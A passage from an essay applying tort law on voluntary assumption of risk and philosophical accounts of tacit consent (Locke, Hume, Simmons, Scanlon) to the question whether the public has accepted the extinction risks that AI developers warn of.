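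In *Dann v Hamilton* (1939) a woman accepted a lift from a man who she knew had been drinking, although she could have taken a bus for twopence. The car crashed, killing him and injuring her. Justice Asquith rejected the defence of volenti and awarded her damages. He said that some drivers might be so drunk that accepting a lift would be like meddling "with an unexploded bomb" or walking along the edge of an unfenced cliff. This driver had not been that drunk, so Asquith did not need to decide whether volenti would apply to one who was. Steinheimer (1940), in *Negligence*, a note in the *Michigan Law Review*, reported the case as holding that the maxim would apply only to extreme and glaring drunkenness, but Asquith had left that question open.

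Asquith also doubted whether anyone could accept another person's negligence in advance. When the woman got into the car, the driver had not yet made the mistake that injured her, so she could not have known the full nature and extent of the risk.

In *Morris v Murray* (1991), Morris and Murray had been drinking all day when Murray, who had a pilot's licence and a light aircraft, suggested a flight. Morris drove them to the airfield and helped to refuel the plane and start the engine. It crashed shortly after take-off, killing Murray and severely injuring Morris. An autopsy showed that Murray had drunk the equivalent of 17 whiskies.

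The trial judge rejected the volenti defence but cut Morris's damages by 20% because he had been careless about his own safety. The Court of Appeal accepted the defence and awarded him nothing. Lord Justice Fox said that the danger was "both obvious and great", that Morris was sober enough to appreciate it, and that by joining the flight he had "implicitly waived his rights" if Murray flew carelessly.

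The most important difference between the cases was how drunk the driver and the pilot were. Asquith thought that a passenger could not accept mistakes that the driver had not yet made. But the pilot had drunk 17 whiskies and was unfit to fly before he reached the runway, so Morris could see nearly all of the danger in advance. The appeal judges also thought that flying was much riskier than driving and needed more precise control. Besides accepting a lift, Morris had helped to get the plane into the air, for a trip that neither man needed to make.

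In 1950, however, the High Court of Australia decided against a passenger who had spent hours drinking with the driver, and two of its judges relied on volenti. Britain's Parliament has since abolished the defence for passengers in motor vehicles on public roads, so a passenger like the one in *Dann v Hamilton* would win today however drunk the driver was, although her damages might be reduced.

Even in *Morris v Murray*, the judges inferred Morris's acceptance of the risk from what he did that afternoon, not from his knowledge alone. He could easily have declined to do any of it.

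### What a notice can do

Businesses have often tried to get people to accept a risk by putting up a sign. Section 2(1) of the UK's Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 stopped them from using contract terms or notices to avoid liability for negligently killing or injuring someone. But the owner of a climbing wall could concede that a sign did not exclude liability and still argue that customers who had read it had voluntarily accepted the risk.

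Under section 2(3), where a term or notice purports to exclude or restrict liability for negligence, a person's "agreement to or awareness of it" does not by itself show that she voluntarily accepted any risk, though other evidence might. The Consumer Rights Act 2015 now has an equivalent rule for dealings between businesses and consumers.

The AI warnings fall outside these rules because they do not claim to exclude anyone's liability. That also makes them weaker evidence of acceptance than a disclaimer would be. If a customer can read a sign disclaiming responsibility, and even agree to it, without accepting the risk, it is hard to see how a podcast listener accepts a risk by hearing Altman say that the bad case is "lights out for all of us".

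The American rules are similar. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, summarised them in its *Restatement (Second) of Torts* in 1965. Under section 496C, a person loses her claim if she fully understands a risk and voluntarily enters or stays in the area where it exists, in circumstances that show she is willing to accept it. Section 496D adds that, unless she expressly agreed to the risk, she must have known of it and appreciated that it was unreasonable. Smith would therefore have had to know that there were stones above him and also understand that the crane crew were exposing him to more danger than they should.

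The rule covers people who "remain" only if they choose to, and in a way that shows they are willing. Everyone who reads the warnings about AI remains on Earth, so that word is the best support for the claim that the public has accepted the risk, but remaining is not enough by itself.

### Whether the defence should exist

*Rethinking Risk-taking* argues for abolishing volenti altogether. It examines 68 English cases in which courts considered the defence in detail and finds that it succeeded in only 16. Changes in the law since then would rule it out in most of those 16.

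The first argument for abolition is that the defence most often denies compensation to people with little money or power. They have fewer ways to avoid danger, so they appear to accept more of it. The second is that the defence is inconsistent with the 1977 Act, under which a customer cannot give up her claim for negligent injury by signing a contract. It is odd that a court can still decide that she gave it up by her behaviour. The article also argues that judges have never properly explained what counts as genuine agreement. People who cross the road know that some drivers are careless, but nobody thinks they have agreed to be injured.

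Under the article's proposal, courts could split the loss. Two of the appeal judges in *Morris v Murray* said they would have halved the damages if volenti had not applied. This would have recognised Morris's foolishness without treating Murray as blameless. If the defendant did nothing wrong, the claim would fail for that reason. The article gives the example of a woman who fell while sliding down the banister of a pub. The risk was obvious and the pub had no duty to warn her of it, so the court did not need to decide whether she had accepted it.

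The hardest case for the abolitionists is *ICI v Shatwell* (1964), in which two workers who knew the danger deliberately disobeyed a safety order together. One of them sued their employer for the other's part in it. The trial judge awarded him half his damages, but the House of Lords awarded him nothing. Viscount Radcliffe called it "an indefensible result" that a blameless employer should have to pay. Many people would agree that someone who joins wholeheartedly in a dangerous plan should not be able to make a third party pay for his injuries.

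In a 1987 article, the American legal scholar Kenneth Simons offered a way to keep the defence for such people. He proposed that a person fully accepts a risk only if she prefers it to the safer option that the defendant should have offered her. A passenger who begs a driver to speed because she enjoys it has this full preference, but one who rides with a drunk driver because the last bus has gone does not, since she would rather the driver were sober. Smith preferred working under the crane to losing his job, but he would have preferred a safe crane to either.

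Payne thought volenti was not really a defence. In his view, a person's acceptance of a risk is one of the facts that determine whether the defendant took reasonable care, and the crucial question is whether the defendant reasonably believed the person had accepted it. His example was a six-year-old boy whose father took him to an ice hockey match, where a puck flew out of the arena and hit the boy. The Court of Appeal treated the boy as having consented to this risk. A six-year-old hardly agrees to such a risk, and the decision makes more sense as a finding that the rink had taken reasonable care.

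Payne supported his theory by pointing out that whenever courts had found that someone consented to a risk, they had also found that the defendant was careful or that his carelessness did not cause the injury. *Morris v Murray* later broke this pattern, because the court found consent even though the pilot was clearly careless.

Simons's test is the most convincing of the three, because it explains why the worker under the crane should win and the two who defied the safety order should not. But it is hard to apply, because courts seldom know what a person would have preferred if the defendant had behaved properly. The choice between the theories makes little difference to the five-step argument, since under all three, knowing of a danger and staying is not enough to show acceptance.

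### A reader who understood every warning

These cases can't be applied directly to human extinction, which would leave nobody to sue and no court to hear the claim. They are still useful because judges had to decide what an injured person's conduct showed about the risks she had accepted.

A legal defence is also different from a moral permission. The decision in *Morris v Murray* spared the dead pilot's estate from compensating his friend Morris, but it did not establish that Murray was right to fly after 17 whiskies. Morris could still have said that Murray should have stayed on the ground. So even if a developer could prove every element of volenti against someone, it would not have shown that it was entitled to put her in danger.

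Even for a nurse in Leeds who has read all the AI warnings, the first element is in doubt. The developers do not know how large the danger is, so they cannot have told her its full extent, and if Hubinger is right, it will come mainly from systems that nobody has built yet. She is less able to judge the danger than the woman in *Dann v Hamilton*, who could at least see the driver. But suppose that the nurse somehow understands everything, including the true probability of extinction and how it would happen.

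The second element, voluntary acceptance, is still missing. Morris faced no danger until he got into the plane, whereas the nurse was already in danger before she read about AI and would have been in the same danger if she had never read about it. She only carried on living where she was, with no reasonable alternative, and a court could not interpret that as taking on the risk.

The third element fails too. No developer has asked the nurse to release it from responsibility, and she has not offered to. If asked Lord Watson's question, whether she had agreed that the loss would be hers and not the company's, she could truthfully say that the subject had never come up. She might think some risk from AI is worth taking for better medicine and still object to companies racing each other, much as a worker might accept the ordinary hazards of drilling but not the stones overhead.

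The argument is stronger if she pays for a chatbot. Morris helped to refuel the plane, and her subscription helps to fund the company she believes is endangering her. But Morris would have been safe if he had gone home, whereas cancelling her subscription would barely reduce her danger. The chatbot is also not the thing she fears, if the danger lies in later systems. A critic could fairly say she shares some blame for what the company does with her money. That would be closer to contributory negligence than to consent, and it would not apply to anyone who isn't a customer.

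She also does not have to stop using AI before she can object to how companies develop it. Smith won his case even though he had gone back to work under the crane after complaining about it.

Some people do come close to accepting the risk. An engineer resembles Morris at the airfield if she takes a job at a frontier developer, knows what her colleagues fear and could easily work elsewhere. An enthusiast might pass Simons's test if he wants superintelligence as soon as possible and would turn down a slower, safer route. But both can accept the danger only for themselves, not for people such as the engineer's children or the nurse, who have not accepted it.

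Under Payne's approach, a developer would have to show that it reasonably believed the public had accepted the risk. That would be difficult in late 2026, when members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and an Anthropic researcher had resigned in protest.

### The warning as evidence against the speaker

A warning can also count against the person who gives it, by showing that he knew of the risk. The American Law Institute's Model Penal Code (1962), which many American states have drawn on for their criminal law, says that a person acts recklessly when he "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Ignoring the risk must be a gross departure from how a law-abiding person would behave in his situation. Someone who ought to have known of such a risk but did not is negligent, which the Code treats as less serious.

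Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the risk. A driver who fails to notice that her brakes are worn may be negligent. If she tells her passengers that the brakes might fail and then drives down a steep hill for fun, she is reckless, and her warning is the best evidence that she knew of the risk.

A company leader who publicly puts the chance of human extinction at 10% or 20% will similarly find it very hard to claim later that he did not know of the danger. The Code does not say how probable a harm must be to count as substantial, but people take much smaller chances of death seriously, and here everyone is a possible victim. The Code also makes it an offence to recklessly put another person in danger of death or serious injury, even if nobody is hurt.

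But awareness is only part of the definition of recklessness. A surgeon who knows that an operation has a 10% chance of killing her patient isn't reckless if he needs it and has agreed to it. A developer could argue that the benefits of AI justify the risk, or that it reduces the danger by building the technology more carefully than its rivals would. It could add that a company with a large safety team is not disregarding the risk. The warnings don't refute any of these arguments, though they do prevent the developer from claiming it didn't know about the risk.

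One objection is that using a company's warnings against it punishes honesty. Lawyers would then tell companies to keep quiet, and the public would learn less. This is a real drawback, but a company that hides a danger it knows about is no less reckless than one that discloses it. It has also deceived people, and it is harder to catch.

If a shop repairs its stairs after a customer falls, the US Federal Rules of Evidence generally bar the customer from using the repair to prove negligence, partly so that fear of lawsuits does not discourage repairs. Lawmakers could protect candid warnings about AI in the same way. Prosecutors could then not use a warning to show what the speaker knew, but the people who heard it would still not have consented to the risk.

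## When no one can stay clear of the danger

In *Morris v Murray*, Morris lost his claim partly because he could easily have gone home instead of getting into the plane. Courts are most willing to infer that someone accepted a risk when he could easily have avoided it, and nobody can easily avoid human extinction.

### The man who could have stayed at home

In the 1920s an amusement park at Coney Island, New York, had a ride called the Flopper, a moving belt that ran up a slope between padded walls. Visitors tried to stand or sit on it, and many fell. James Murphy and his party watched other people fall before joining in. Murphy fell and broke his kneecap, then sued the park and won before a jury.

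New York's highest court threw out the verdict and ordered a new trial. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), Chief Judge Cardozo held that a person who joins in such a sport accepts its dangers "so far as they are obvious and necessary". The ride's name warned of the danger, and the sight of people falling made it clearer. The young woman, who later married Murphy, had told the court "I took a chance". Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home", meaning that anyone who disliked the danger could choose not to ride.

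The chance of falling was also what made the Flopper fun, so Murphy had chosen the danger that hurt him. The risk of human extinction is not why people subscribe to a chatbot, and the chatbot would be just as useful without that risk.

Cardozo said he would have treated some dangers differently, even on a ride that people chose freely. One was a danger so serious that visitors would assume someone had taken precautions against it. Many people who hear that AI might kill everyone probably make that assumption, since they would not expect a government to let companies carry on otherwise. Another was a game that hurt too many people to continue unchanged. But the park estimated that 250,000 people used the Flopper each year, and a nurse at its emergency hospital knew of no earlier broken bones. If the ride had killed one visitor in ten, a clear sign at the gate would not have excused the park.

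### The man with the hog at his door

Paul Marshall and John Ranne lived in Dallas and owned neighbouring farms. Ranne's boar escaped and roamed Marshall's land for several weeks. By Marshall's account, it charged him ten to twelve times, attacked his wife four or five times and repeatedly trapped him in his outhouse. One day in January 1970, after feeding his hogs, he looked around for the boar, did not see it and set off for his truck to return to Dallas. The boar came up behind him about thirty feet from the truck and bit his hand severely.

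Marshall knew the danger very well. That same day he had left a note on Ranne's gate saying that the boar stalked his family "like a cat stalks a mouse". A jury found that he had voluntarily exposed himself to an attack, and the trial judge ruled for Ranne. On appeal, in *Marshall v. Ranne*, Guittard (1973) found enough evidence to support the jury's finding.

The Texas Supreme Court disagreed. In *Marshall v. Ranne* (1974), Justice Pope wrote that Marshall had "only a choice of evils". He could stay a prisoner in his house or risk the walk to his truck, and Ranne had wrongly forced that choice on him.

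Pope relied on section 496E of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*. Under this section, a person's acceptance of a risk is not voluntary if the defendant's wrongful conduct has left him no reasonable alternative that would let him do one of two things:

- avert harm to himself or someone else
- exercise or protect a right that the defendant is not entitled to take away.

Marshall could have avoided the harm by staying indoors, but he had a right to cross his own land. An alternative that would keep a person safe is therefore reasonable only if it does not require him to give up something the defendant has no right to take.

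Ranne argued that Marshall, an expert shot with two guns, could have killed the boar. A witness said that when Ranne visited Marshall in hospital, he admitted knowing the boar was vicious and asked why Marshall had not killed it. Pope answered that killing a neighbour's animal might have been a crime, so it was not a reasonable alternative either.

Pope compared two earlier Texas cases. In *Harvey v. Seale* (1962), a nine-year-old girl could avoid a hole that the landlord had failed to repair only by giving up the use of the porch at her family's rented home. The court refused to let the landlord adopt a "take it or leave it" attitude. In *Rabb v. Coleman* (1971), the court held that the defence could apply to a landowner who fully understood the danger and could have escaped it by moving a short distance, giving up almost nothing.

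Texas abolished the defence of voluntary assumption of risk in 1975, as the Texas Court of Appeals noted in *Thornal v. Cargill, Inc.* (1978), but Pope's opinion is still a good account of when a choice is free. It applies with more force to AI than to the boar, because Marshall would have been safe indoors, while the nurse in Leeds who has read every AI warning would be in just as much danger behind a locked door.

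Section 496E applies only when the defendant's own wrong has removed the alternatives. Suppose a man with a broken leg accepts a lift on an empty road from a driver who tells him the brakes are bad. He has no real choice, but the section does not help him because the driver did not cause that. A developer could similarly say that it has done nothing wrong by building AI, and that it is nobody's fault that the public cannot avoid the danger.

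The developer gains nothing, however, by claiming that people accepted the risk. If the developer is right that it has done nothing wrong, it does not need their acceptance, but it does need to show that building AI is justified. If it is wrong to endanger people without their agreement, the developer's own conduct has left them no way to avoid the danger, and the law would not treat their exposure to it as voluntary.

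### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeper

Political philosophers have argued for centuries about whether people can consent to something just by staying where they are. John Locke held that only a person's own consent could make him subject to a government. Since most people never expressly promise to obey one, he argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that they consent tacitly by owning land in a country, lodging there for a week or even "barely travelling freely on the highway". If someone can consent to a government's authority by using its roads, perhaps he can also consent to the risks of AI by living in a world where companies build it.

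But Locke allowed a person to withdraw his tacit consent. It lasted only as long as he enjoyed the property or the roads. He could give up his land, leave, and join another commonwealth or help to found one in an empty part of the world. Locke also thought that no one could bind his children by his own agreement. The American philosopher A. John Simmons (1979), in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, points to a further limit on consent in Locke. Locke believed that a man has no power over his own life, and so cannot consent to put himself under another's absolute, arbitrary power.

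The philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), doubted that most people were free to leave their country. A poor peasant or artisan, he wrote, knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. To say that he freely chooses to stay, Hume argued, is like saying that a man freely accepts a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, "though he was carried on board while asleep" and would drown if he left. Hume thought staying could imply consent only where a person believes the matter depends on his choice.

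Someone who learned about the risk of extinction in September 2026 resembles Hume's passenger. AI development was already under way, no one had asked him about it, and he could not escape the risk. Hume also described the best case for tacit consent, a foreigner who settles in a country after learning about its government and laws. Unlike the nurse, the engineer who knowingly joins a frontier developer resembles this settler.

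Other philosophers have worried less about how hard it is to leave. In Plato's *Crito*, Socrates imagines the laws of Athens telling him that any adult who dislikes them may take his property and go, and that whoever stays has agreed to obey. The political theorist Joseph Tussman argued that staying can be a voluntary choice even if emigration is unpleasant, and that people who deny this confuse "convenience with necessity". Simmons replied that most people value their home, family and friends above all else, and cannot take them along when they emigrate.

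Tussman has a point, because people often make binding choices between unattractive options. But his argument, like Locke's, requires a real alternative. A person could escape the laws of Athens by leaving, but no one can escape a danger that covers the whole planet by moving from Leeds to Nairobi.

### When silence counts

Simmons accepted that silence can sometimes be tacit consent. In his main example, a company chairman tells the board that next week's meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday and asks whether anyone objects. By staying silent, the members agree to the change as fully as if they had said "aye", because everyone in the room understands what silence means.

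Simmons set five conditions that a situation must normally meet before silence can count as consent. Most of them are not met when someone says nothing after a warning about AI.

1. It must be perfectly clear that the situation calls for consent, and the silent person must know this. None of the company leaders who warned about extinction asked the public for permission. Truthdig complains that OpenAI and Anthropic never even asked people whether they wanted chatbots. Someone who heard Musk give odds of 10% or 20% had no reason to think that her silence would answer a question.
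2. People must have a definite period in which to object, and must know how to do so. The chairman paused for objections. The AI warnings set no such period and named nobody who would receive objections.
3. People must be able to tell when it is too late to object. The board members knew that their chance had passed when the chairman moved on. The AI warnings gave no such signal.
4. Objecting must be reasonably easy. Simmons imagines a board whose members can object only by performing a perfect back handspring. Most people can easily say that they object to the development of AI. But if they can object only by escaping the danger, the condition fails for everyone.
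5. Objecting must not have terrible consequences for the objector. In another of Simmons's examples, the chairman asks objectors to cut off an arm. Most people in free countries can criticise AI companies at little cost, so they usually meet this condition, though an employee may have more to lose.

Even when speaking up is easy, people may keep quiet because they expect to be ignored. So the last two conditions don't let a defender of the companies conclude that everyone who keeps quiet has little objection, though this may be true of some. Simmons defines consent as giving someone a right to act in an area where normally only the person consenting is free to act. The chairman needed the board's agreement to move the meeting, but a developer can go ahead whether or not an ordinary person objects, so her silence gives it nothing that her objection would have withheld.

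Simmons also separates consenting from approving. A board member who hates Tuesdays but says nothing when a Tuesday meeting is proposed has consented to it, while an absent colleague who loves Tuesdays has not. Polls about AI measure attitudes, so they do not show that people who like the technology have given anyone permission. Nor would a poll showing disapproval release a person from an agreement she had made.

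*Tacit Consent and Political Legitimacy* (Cíbik 2022) proposes a less demanding account of tacit consent, defining it as the absence of active dissent, and argues that it could then help to explain why a government is legitimate. Applied to AI, this definition would count many quiet people as consenting. It would not count Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in protest, or anyone else who has campaigned against superintelligence. A company cannot build a technology that endangers only the people who kept quiet, so it would still be endangering the dissenters without their consent.

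Davis (2017) defends Locke in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent* by treating tacit consent as a reasonable presumption that someone has actually consented, which contrary evidence can defeat. This would make it easier to claim that people had accepted the risk, but the nurse could defeat the presumption simply by saying that she had never agreed. A developer would also have to explain why anyone should presume that she had agreed, since she would be in the same place doing the same things if she had refused.

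### Whether users have agreed

A person who uses a chatbot every day is the best example for anyone who claims that the public has accepted the risk, because she has done more than stay silent. She sought out the product, may pay for it, and would miss it if it disappeared. She may also have read that the company that makes it fears its own technology.

A chatbot user has probably accepted some risks. A comment in *Restatement (Second) of Torts § 496A* describes a contractor who keeps working with a dangerous machine supplied by his employer, even though the employer has been told about the danger and has failed to repair or replace the machine. He may be acting sensibly and carefully, but he has still accepted the risk if his choice was voluntary. Similarly, a user who knows that chatbots make mistakes and lets one fill in her tax return has probably accepted that it may get the tax wrong,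 since she could have done the sums herself or paid an accountant.

The risk of extinction is not a risk of the product in this sense if it comes mainly from systems that companies have yet to build. A customer who buys fireworks does not consent to the manufacturer building a bomb in the same factory. Likewise, a person can be glad that AI predicts protein shapes or helps her write letters and still not want anyone to build a machine that outthinks all of humanity.

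Paying towards a danger is different from permitting it, so a developer who replies that her money helps to pay for that machine has not shown that she consented to the danger. If a man buys bread every day from a baker who is openly saving up for a vicious dog, he helps to pay for the dog, but he does not agree to let it bite him.

Simmons thinks Locke made a similar mistake about roads when he treated enjoying the benefits of government as a kind of consent. According to Simmons, taking a benefit may be connected with consent without being an act of consent. It may show that the person would have agreed if asked. It may make sense only if she is ready to agree. Or it may create the same duty as agreeing would have, as when someone joins a baseball game and has to accept the umpire's decisions.

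None of these connections is strong enough in the case of a chatbot. Using one does not show that a person would agree to a 10% chance of extinction if a company asked her. It is also not pointless or foolish for someone who opposes superintelligence to use a chatbot, since it works just as well for her.

The baseball example is more promising for the developer. Simmons discusses H. L. A. Hart and John Rawls's principle of fair play, under which people who benefit from a cooperative scheme owe it to the other participants to do their share. If nine friends sell old newspapers to raise money for their softball team, a player who never helps collect them treats the others unfairly. But a chatbot customer already does her share by paying the price and following the rules of the service. Fairness to other customers does not require her to accept a chance of death, especially one that falls equally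 on people who get nothing from the scheme.

A company could try to remove the doubt by having customers expressly accept the risk of extinction in its terms of service. Simmons's encyclopedia entry *Forms and conditions* (1998) notes that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to let oneself be killed. That does not settle the matter, because people can validly accept a chance of death, as patients do before major surgery. The bigger problem is that customers could not avoid the risk by refusing the clause. A patient who refuses surgery avoids the risks of the operation, but a customer who refused the clause would lose access to the chatbot and still face the risk of extinction.

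The clause would also bind only the people who agreed to it. If 1.2 billion people use AI products and all of them accept the risk, the other 6.8 billion of the world's roughly eight billion people, or 85%, have not accepted it but face the same danger. Some of them may have avoided AI because they heard the warnings, which is all that "stay at home" could require of them, and they are still in danger.

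### What one person could change by quitting

A simple calculation shows how little protection a user would get by giving up AI. Assume that the risk of extinction is 10% with 1.2 billion users, and that it falls in proportion to the number of users, reaching zero if they all quit. When *n* people use AI, the risk is then

risk = 10% × *n* / 1.2 billion.

If one person quits, her chance of dying in an AI catastrophe falls from 10% to about 9.99999999%. The reduction is 10% divided by 1.2 billion, or 1 in 12 billion, so she is less likely to benefit from it than to toss 33 heads in a row.

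These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. They probably overstate how far one person can avoid the danger by quitting. Developers also get money from investors and businesses, and some would probably continue for a while without any users. If one company lost customers, a rival might take over its work.

The average reduction in risk per lost customer would be the same if companies did not respond to each loss but might cancel a project for each million customers lost. With 1.2 billion users there would be 1,200 such steps, each lowering the risk by 1 in 12,000. One person would have about a one-in-a-million chance of triggering a step by leaving, so the expected reduction would still be 1 in 12 billion.

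Even so, the calculation gives her a reason to quit the chatbot for other people's sake. If extinction would kill eight billion people, lowering its probability by 1 in 12 billion saves two-thirds of a life on average. If her real influence is a thousand times smaller, the average gain is one life for every 1,500 people who quit, which many people would still think worth the inconvenience. She may therefore be wrong to keep her subscription. But failing in a duty to others does not give anyone permission to endanger her, just as a driver who neglects her own brakes can still complain about a drunk driver who hits her.

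The best reply to this is that users could quit together. On the same assumptions, the risk would fall to 9% if 120 million people quit, to 5% if half of all users did, and to zero if everyone did. The danger would then be avoidable, and users would be choosing to keep it.

This shows that a group may be able to escape a danger that none of its members can escape alone. It does not show that each member has accepted the danger, because no member faces the group's choice. The group could choose between AI with a 10% risk and no AI with no risk, but an individual can choose only between a chatbot with a 10% risk and no chatbot with practically the same risk. Keeping the chatbot shows only that she values it more than a 1 in 12 billion reduction in her own risk, not whether she would give it up if that made everyone safe.

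A fisherman may support a strict limit on everyone's catch while continuing to fish as much as the law allows. If he alone stopped, he would lose his income and the fish would still disappear, so his fishing doesn't show that he accepts the loss of the fishery. Likewise, a user who would vote to ban superintelligence can keep using her chatbot without contradicting herself.

Users could in principle organise, debate a boycott and agree to be bound by the result. If most of them then chose to keep using AI, they would have a much better claim than they do now to have accepted the risk together. But the 6.8 billion people who do not use AI would still have had no part in the decision.

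## What a warning adds when people can act on it: Scanlon's hazardous-waste case

People can act on most warnings, and philosophers disagree about why someone who ignores one has a weaker complaint if they are harmed. Their theories also have implications for warnings that nobody can act on, such as a warning about the risk of human extinction, which nobody can escape by moving house or cancelling a subscription.

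### Two people and a fence

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1986), in *The Significance of Choice*, imagined a town with hazardous waste in an illegal dump near people's homes. The waste will eventually seep into the water supply if it stays there, so the town's officials decide to move it to a safer place, although digging it up will release dangerous chemicals into the air. The chemicals can damage the lungs of unusually sensitive people who breathe them outdoors, but anyone who stays inside and away from the site will be safe.

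The officials choose a remote disposal site, fence both the old site and the new one, wet the waste down, carry it in covered trucks and work when few people are about. They also warn residents through newspapers, letters, signs, radio, television and vans with loudspeakers.

Two people still get hurt. A man who has missed all the warnings goes for his usual walk. A woman hears them but doesn't take them seriously, so she sneaks past the guards and climbs the fence to get a better look. Alex Voorhoeve named them Walker and Curious in *Scanlon on Substantive Responsibility*.

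Scanlon stipulated that the officials had done everything anyone could reasonably expect, so neither Walker nor Curious can complain, though seemingly for different reasons. Walker can't complain because the officials could not have made his injury any less likely without enormous expense. Curious can't, it seems, because she brought her injury on herself.

Real people sometimes behave like Curious. In *Substantive Responsibility and the Causal Thesis*, the political theorist Zofia Stemplowska quotes an account of a tsunami due to reach Sydney from Chile in February 2010. Despite widespread warnings on television and radio, hundreds of people waited for it on the beaches, and some deliberately swam into it.

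### Two explanations

One explanation is what Scanlon calls the **forfeiture view**, on which a person who knowingly passes up a chance to avoid a harm cannot complain about it. He links this idea to volenti, the maxim behind the legal defence. The view applies even when the choice is sensible. Scanlon imagines another woman who knows about the chemicals but sees that the day is perfect for an outdoor project she cares about. She considers her age and health, decides that the project is worth the risk, and goes outside. On the forfeiture view, she has given up her complaint as fully as Curious has.

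Scanlon's own explanation is the **value-of-choice view**. What matters is how good a position the officials put Curious in, and not what she then did. To judge that position, he considers why people want outcomes to depend on their choices, and he gives three kinds of reason:

- **Instrumental:** a diner who orders for herself is more likely to get a meal she enjoys.
- **Representative:** a husband wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even if she would choose a better one, because the gift then reflects his feelings for her. (Scanlon first called this value "demonstrative".)
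- **Symbolic:** a diner may want to order for herself because leaving it to her sophisticated friends would suggest that she isn't competent.

Nobody wants an opportunity to breathe toxic chemicals, so Scanlon thinks only the instrumental value of choice matters here. Residents want a warning because it makes them less likely to get hurt. That makes the warning one safety measure among several, along with the fences, the covered trucks and the remote site. Curious has no complaint if these measures together put her in a good enough position.

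The standard for "good enough" comes from contractualism, Scanlon's theory that an act is right if it fits principles nobody could reasonably reject. Residents want protection, but they don't want officials to supervise their every move, and they don't want to pay for officials to supervise everyone else. They therefore have reason to accept a division of labour in which officials make the danger easy to avoid and residents take responsibility for avoiding it.

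### Why Scanlon rejects forfeiture

Scanlon's main counterexample is a resident who hears the warning, forgets it, and is exercising in his yard, breathing hard, when the trucks go by. He never decided to take a risk, yet Scanlon thinks he can't complain if the officials did enough to warn and protect him. *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (Scanlon 2013) gives a more ordinary example, in which a gym that is closing tells its members that it will give away anything they leave in their lockers after 1 April. A member who means to collect his tennis racquet but forgets has not chosen to give it up, but the gym may still dispose of it. In both cases, Scanlon thinks having the opportunity to choose matters more than whether the person made a choice.

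He also objects that the forfeiture view exaggerates the importance of the choice relative to the conditions in which someone makes it. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), where he returned to the hazardous-waste case, he argued that a long-term contract should not bind a fourteen-year-old who signed it without adult guidance. Many fourteen-year-olds can choose wisely, but as a group they are too likely to choose badly. Adults make mistakes too, so they also have reason to want some protection from their own choices.

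Voorhoeve thinks the forfeiture view can survive both objections. Its supporters can require adult knowledge and self-control before a choice counts, and the case of the forgetful resident may show only that people can lose a complaint through negligence as well as deliberate choice. Whether the second reply works depends on how one defines the view. Olsaretti (2013), in *Scanlon on Responsibility and the Value of Choice*, describes it as allowing others to make people bear certain burdens *if and only if* they have actively chosen them. The forgetful resident is a counterexample to that version, but not to Voorhoeve's, in which an active choice is sufficient but not necessary.

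This dispute matters to AI companies because Scanlon's view would help them more than the law of volenti. A company relying on Scanlon's view would not need to prove that anyone had accepted the risk of extinction, or even remembered hearing about it. It would need to show only that the public was in a good enough position, and a warning could be part of that.

### Walker, Curious and three policies

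Voorhoeve objects that the warning did not benefit Curious. It made her want to see the site, so she would have been safer if she had never heard it. If a warning matters only because it protects people, it is hard to see how this one helped her.

He develops the objection by giving the officials a choice of policies. *Inform Everyone* sends a standard warning to every resident. *Vivid Warning* uses frightening pictures that would persuade even Curious to stay inside, but they cost more, so the campaign misses Walker. Later he adds *Low Emissions*, under which the officials cover the excavation so well that exposure causes only a cough, but the cover uses money they would need to reach everyone. The officials know from experience that each policy will have the result below, but they don't know which residents will turn out to be Walker and Curious.

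| Policy | What happens to Walker | What happens to Curious |
|---|---|---|
| Inform Everyone | Hears, stays in, stays healthy | Hears, goes to look, suffers severe permanent lung damage |
| Vivid Warning | Never hears, goes out, suffers severe permanent lung damage | Hears, stays in, stays healthy |
| Low Emissions | Never hears, goes out, coughs for a week | Hears, stays in, stays healthy |

Voorhoeve expects most people to prefer Inform Everyone to Vivid Warning, because Curious could have avoided her injury and Walker could not. Scanlon can try to explain this preference by saying that warnings generally help people, and that officials can't be expected to find out how each individual will react. But these officials don't need to find that out, because they already know that a standard warning will lead one resident to the site. Governments use the same kind of knowledge when they put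 pictures of diseased lungs on cigarette packets.

The forfeiture view explains the preference, but it goes wrong when the officials compare Inform Everyone with Low Emissions. On this view, Walker could complain about his cough but Curious could not complain about her ruined lungs, so the officials would have to choose the option in which her lungs are ruined. Voorhoeve thinks this gives far too little weight to protecting people from their own bad choices.

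His alternative is the **potential value of opportunities**. If a person is informed and able to choose freely, the officials should consider what she could achieve and how likely she is to choose well. If she could not reasonably have been expected to avoid the harm, they should consider only how she ends up. Writing V for the value of a person's situation, he ranks the worst-off person under each policy like this:

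V(Walker, Low Emissions) > V(Curious, Inform Everyone) > V(Walker, Vivid Warning)

A person is better off with a week's cough than with a strong temptation to do something disastrous, but better off with that temptation than with a disaster they have no real chance to avoid.

### Stemplowska's criticism

Scanlon defended his view by comparing warnings to vaccines, an idea he took from the philosopher Johann Frick. In one case, a vaccine works for 95% of people, and nobody can know in advance who the other 5% are. Scanlon thinks this vaccine gives everyone some protection, including those who later fall ill. He contrasts it with a lottery in which a random 95% of people get a perfect vaccine and the rest get a placebo. Curious is like someone whose vaccine failed, and Walker is like someone who got the placebo.

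Stemplowska has three objections. First, people can often predict who will ignore a warning. Most of us know somebody who will text while driving, and warning such a person is like giving her a vaccine that doctors know won't work on her. Second, comparing the warning to an imperfect vaccine leaves out that the warning caused Curious to visit the site. A closer match would be a vaccine that always prevents the disease but gives 5% of people suicidal thoughts that lead to their deaths. Third, everyone in the placebo lottery also has a 95% chance of protection before the draw, so it is unclear why the imperfect vaccine does more for people. Stemplowska concludes that if Walker has a complaint, Curious has one too.

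In his *Reply to Zofia Stemplowska*, Scanlon (2013) argued that Voorhoeve's example raises a problem about how contractualism takes account of risk. His answer relied partly on a distinction between natural chances, such as how a body responds to a vaccine, and artificial ones, such as a lottery. Chau (2024), in *Commentary on “Responsibility for Health and the Value of Choice”*, finds this answer hard to grasp and notes that Scanlon himself called it controversial. Chau has a point, because a patient who is dying of the disease has little reason to care whether the cause was her body's response to a vaccine or the result of an official lottery.

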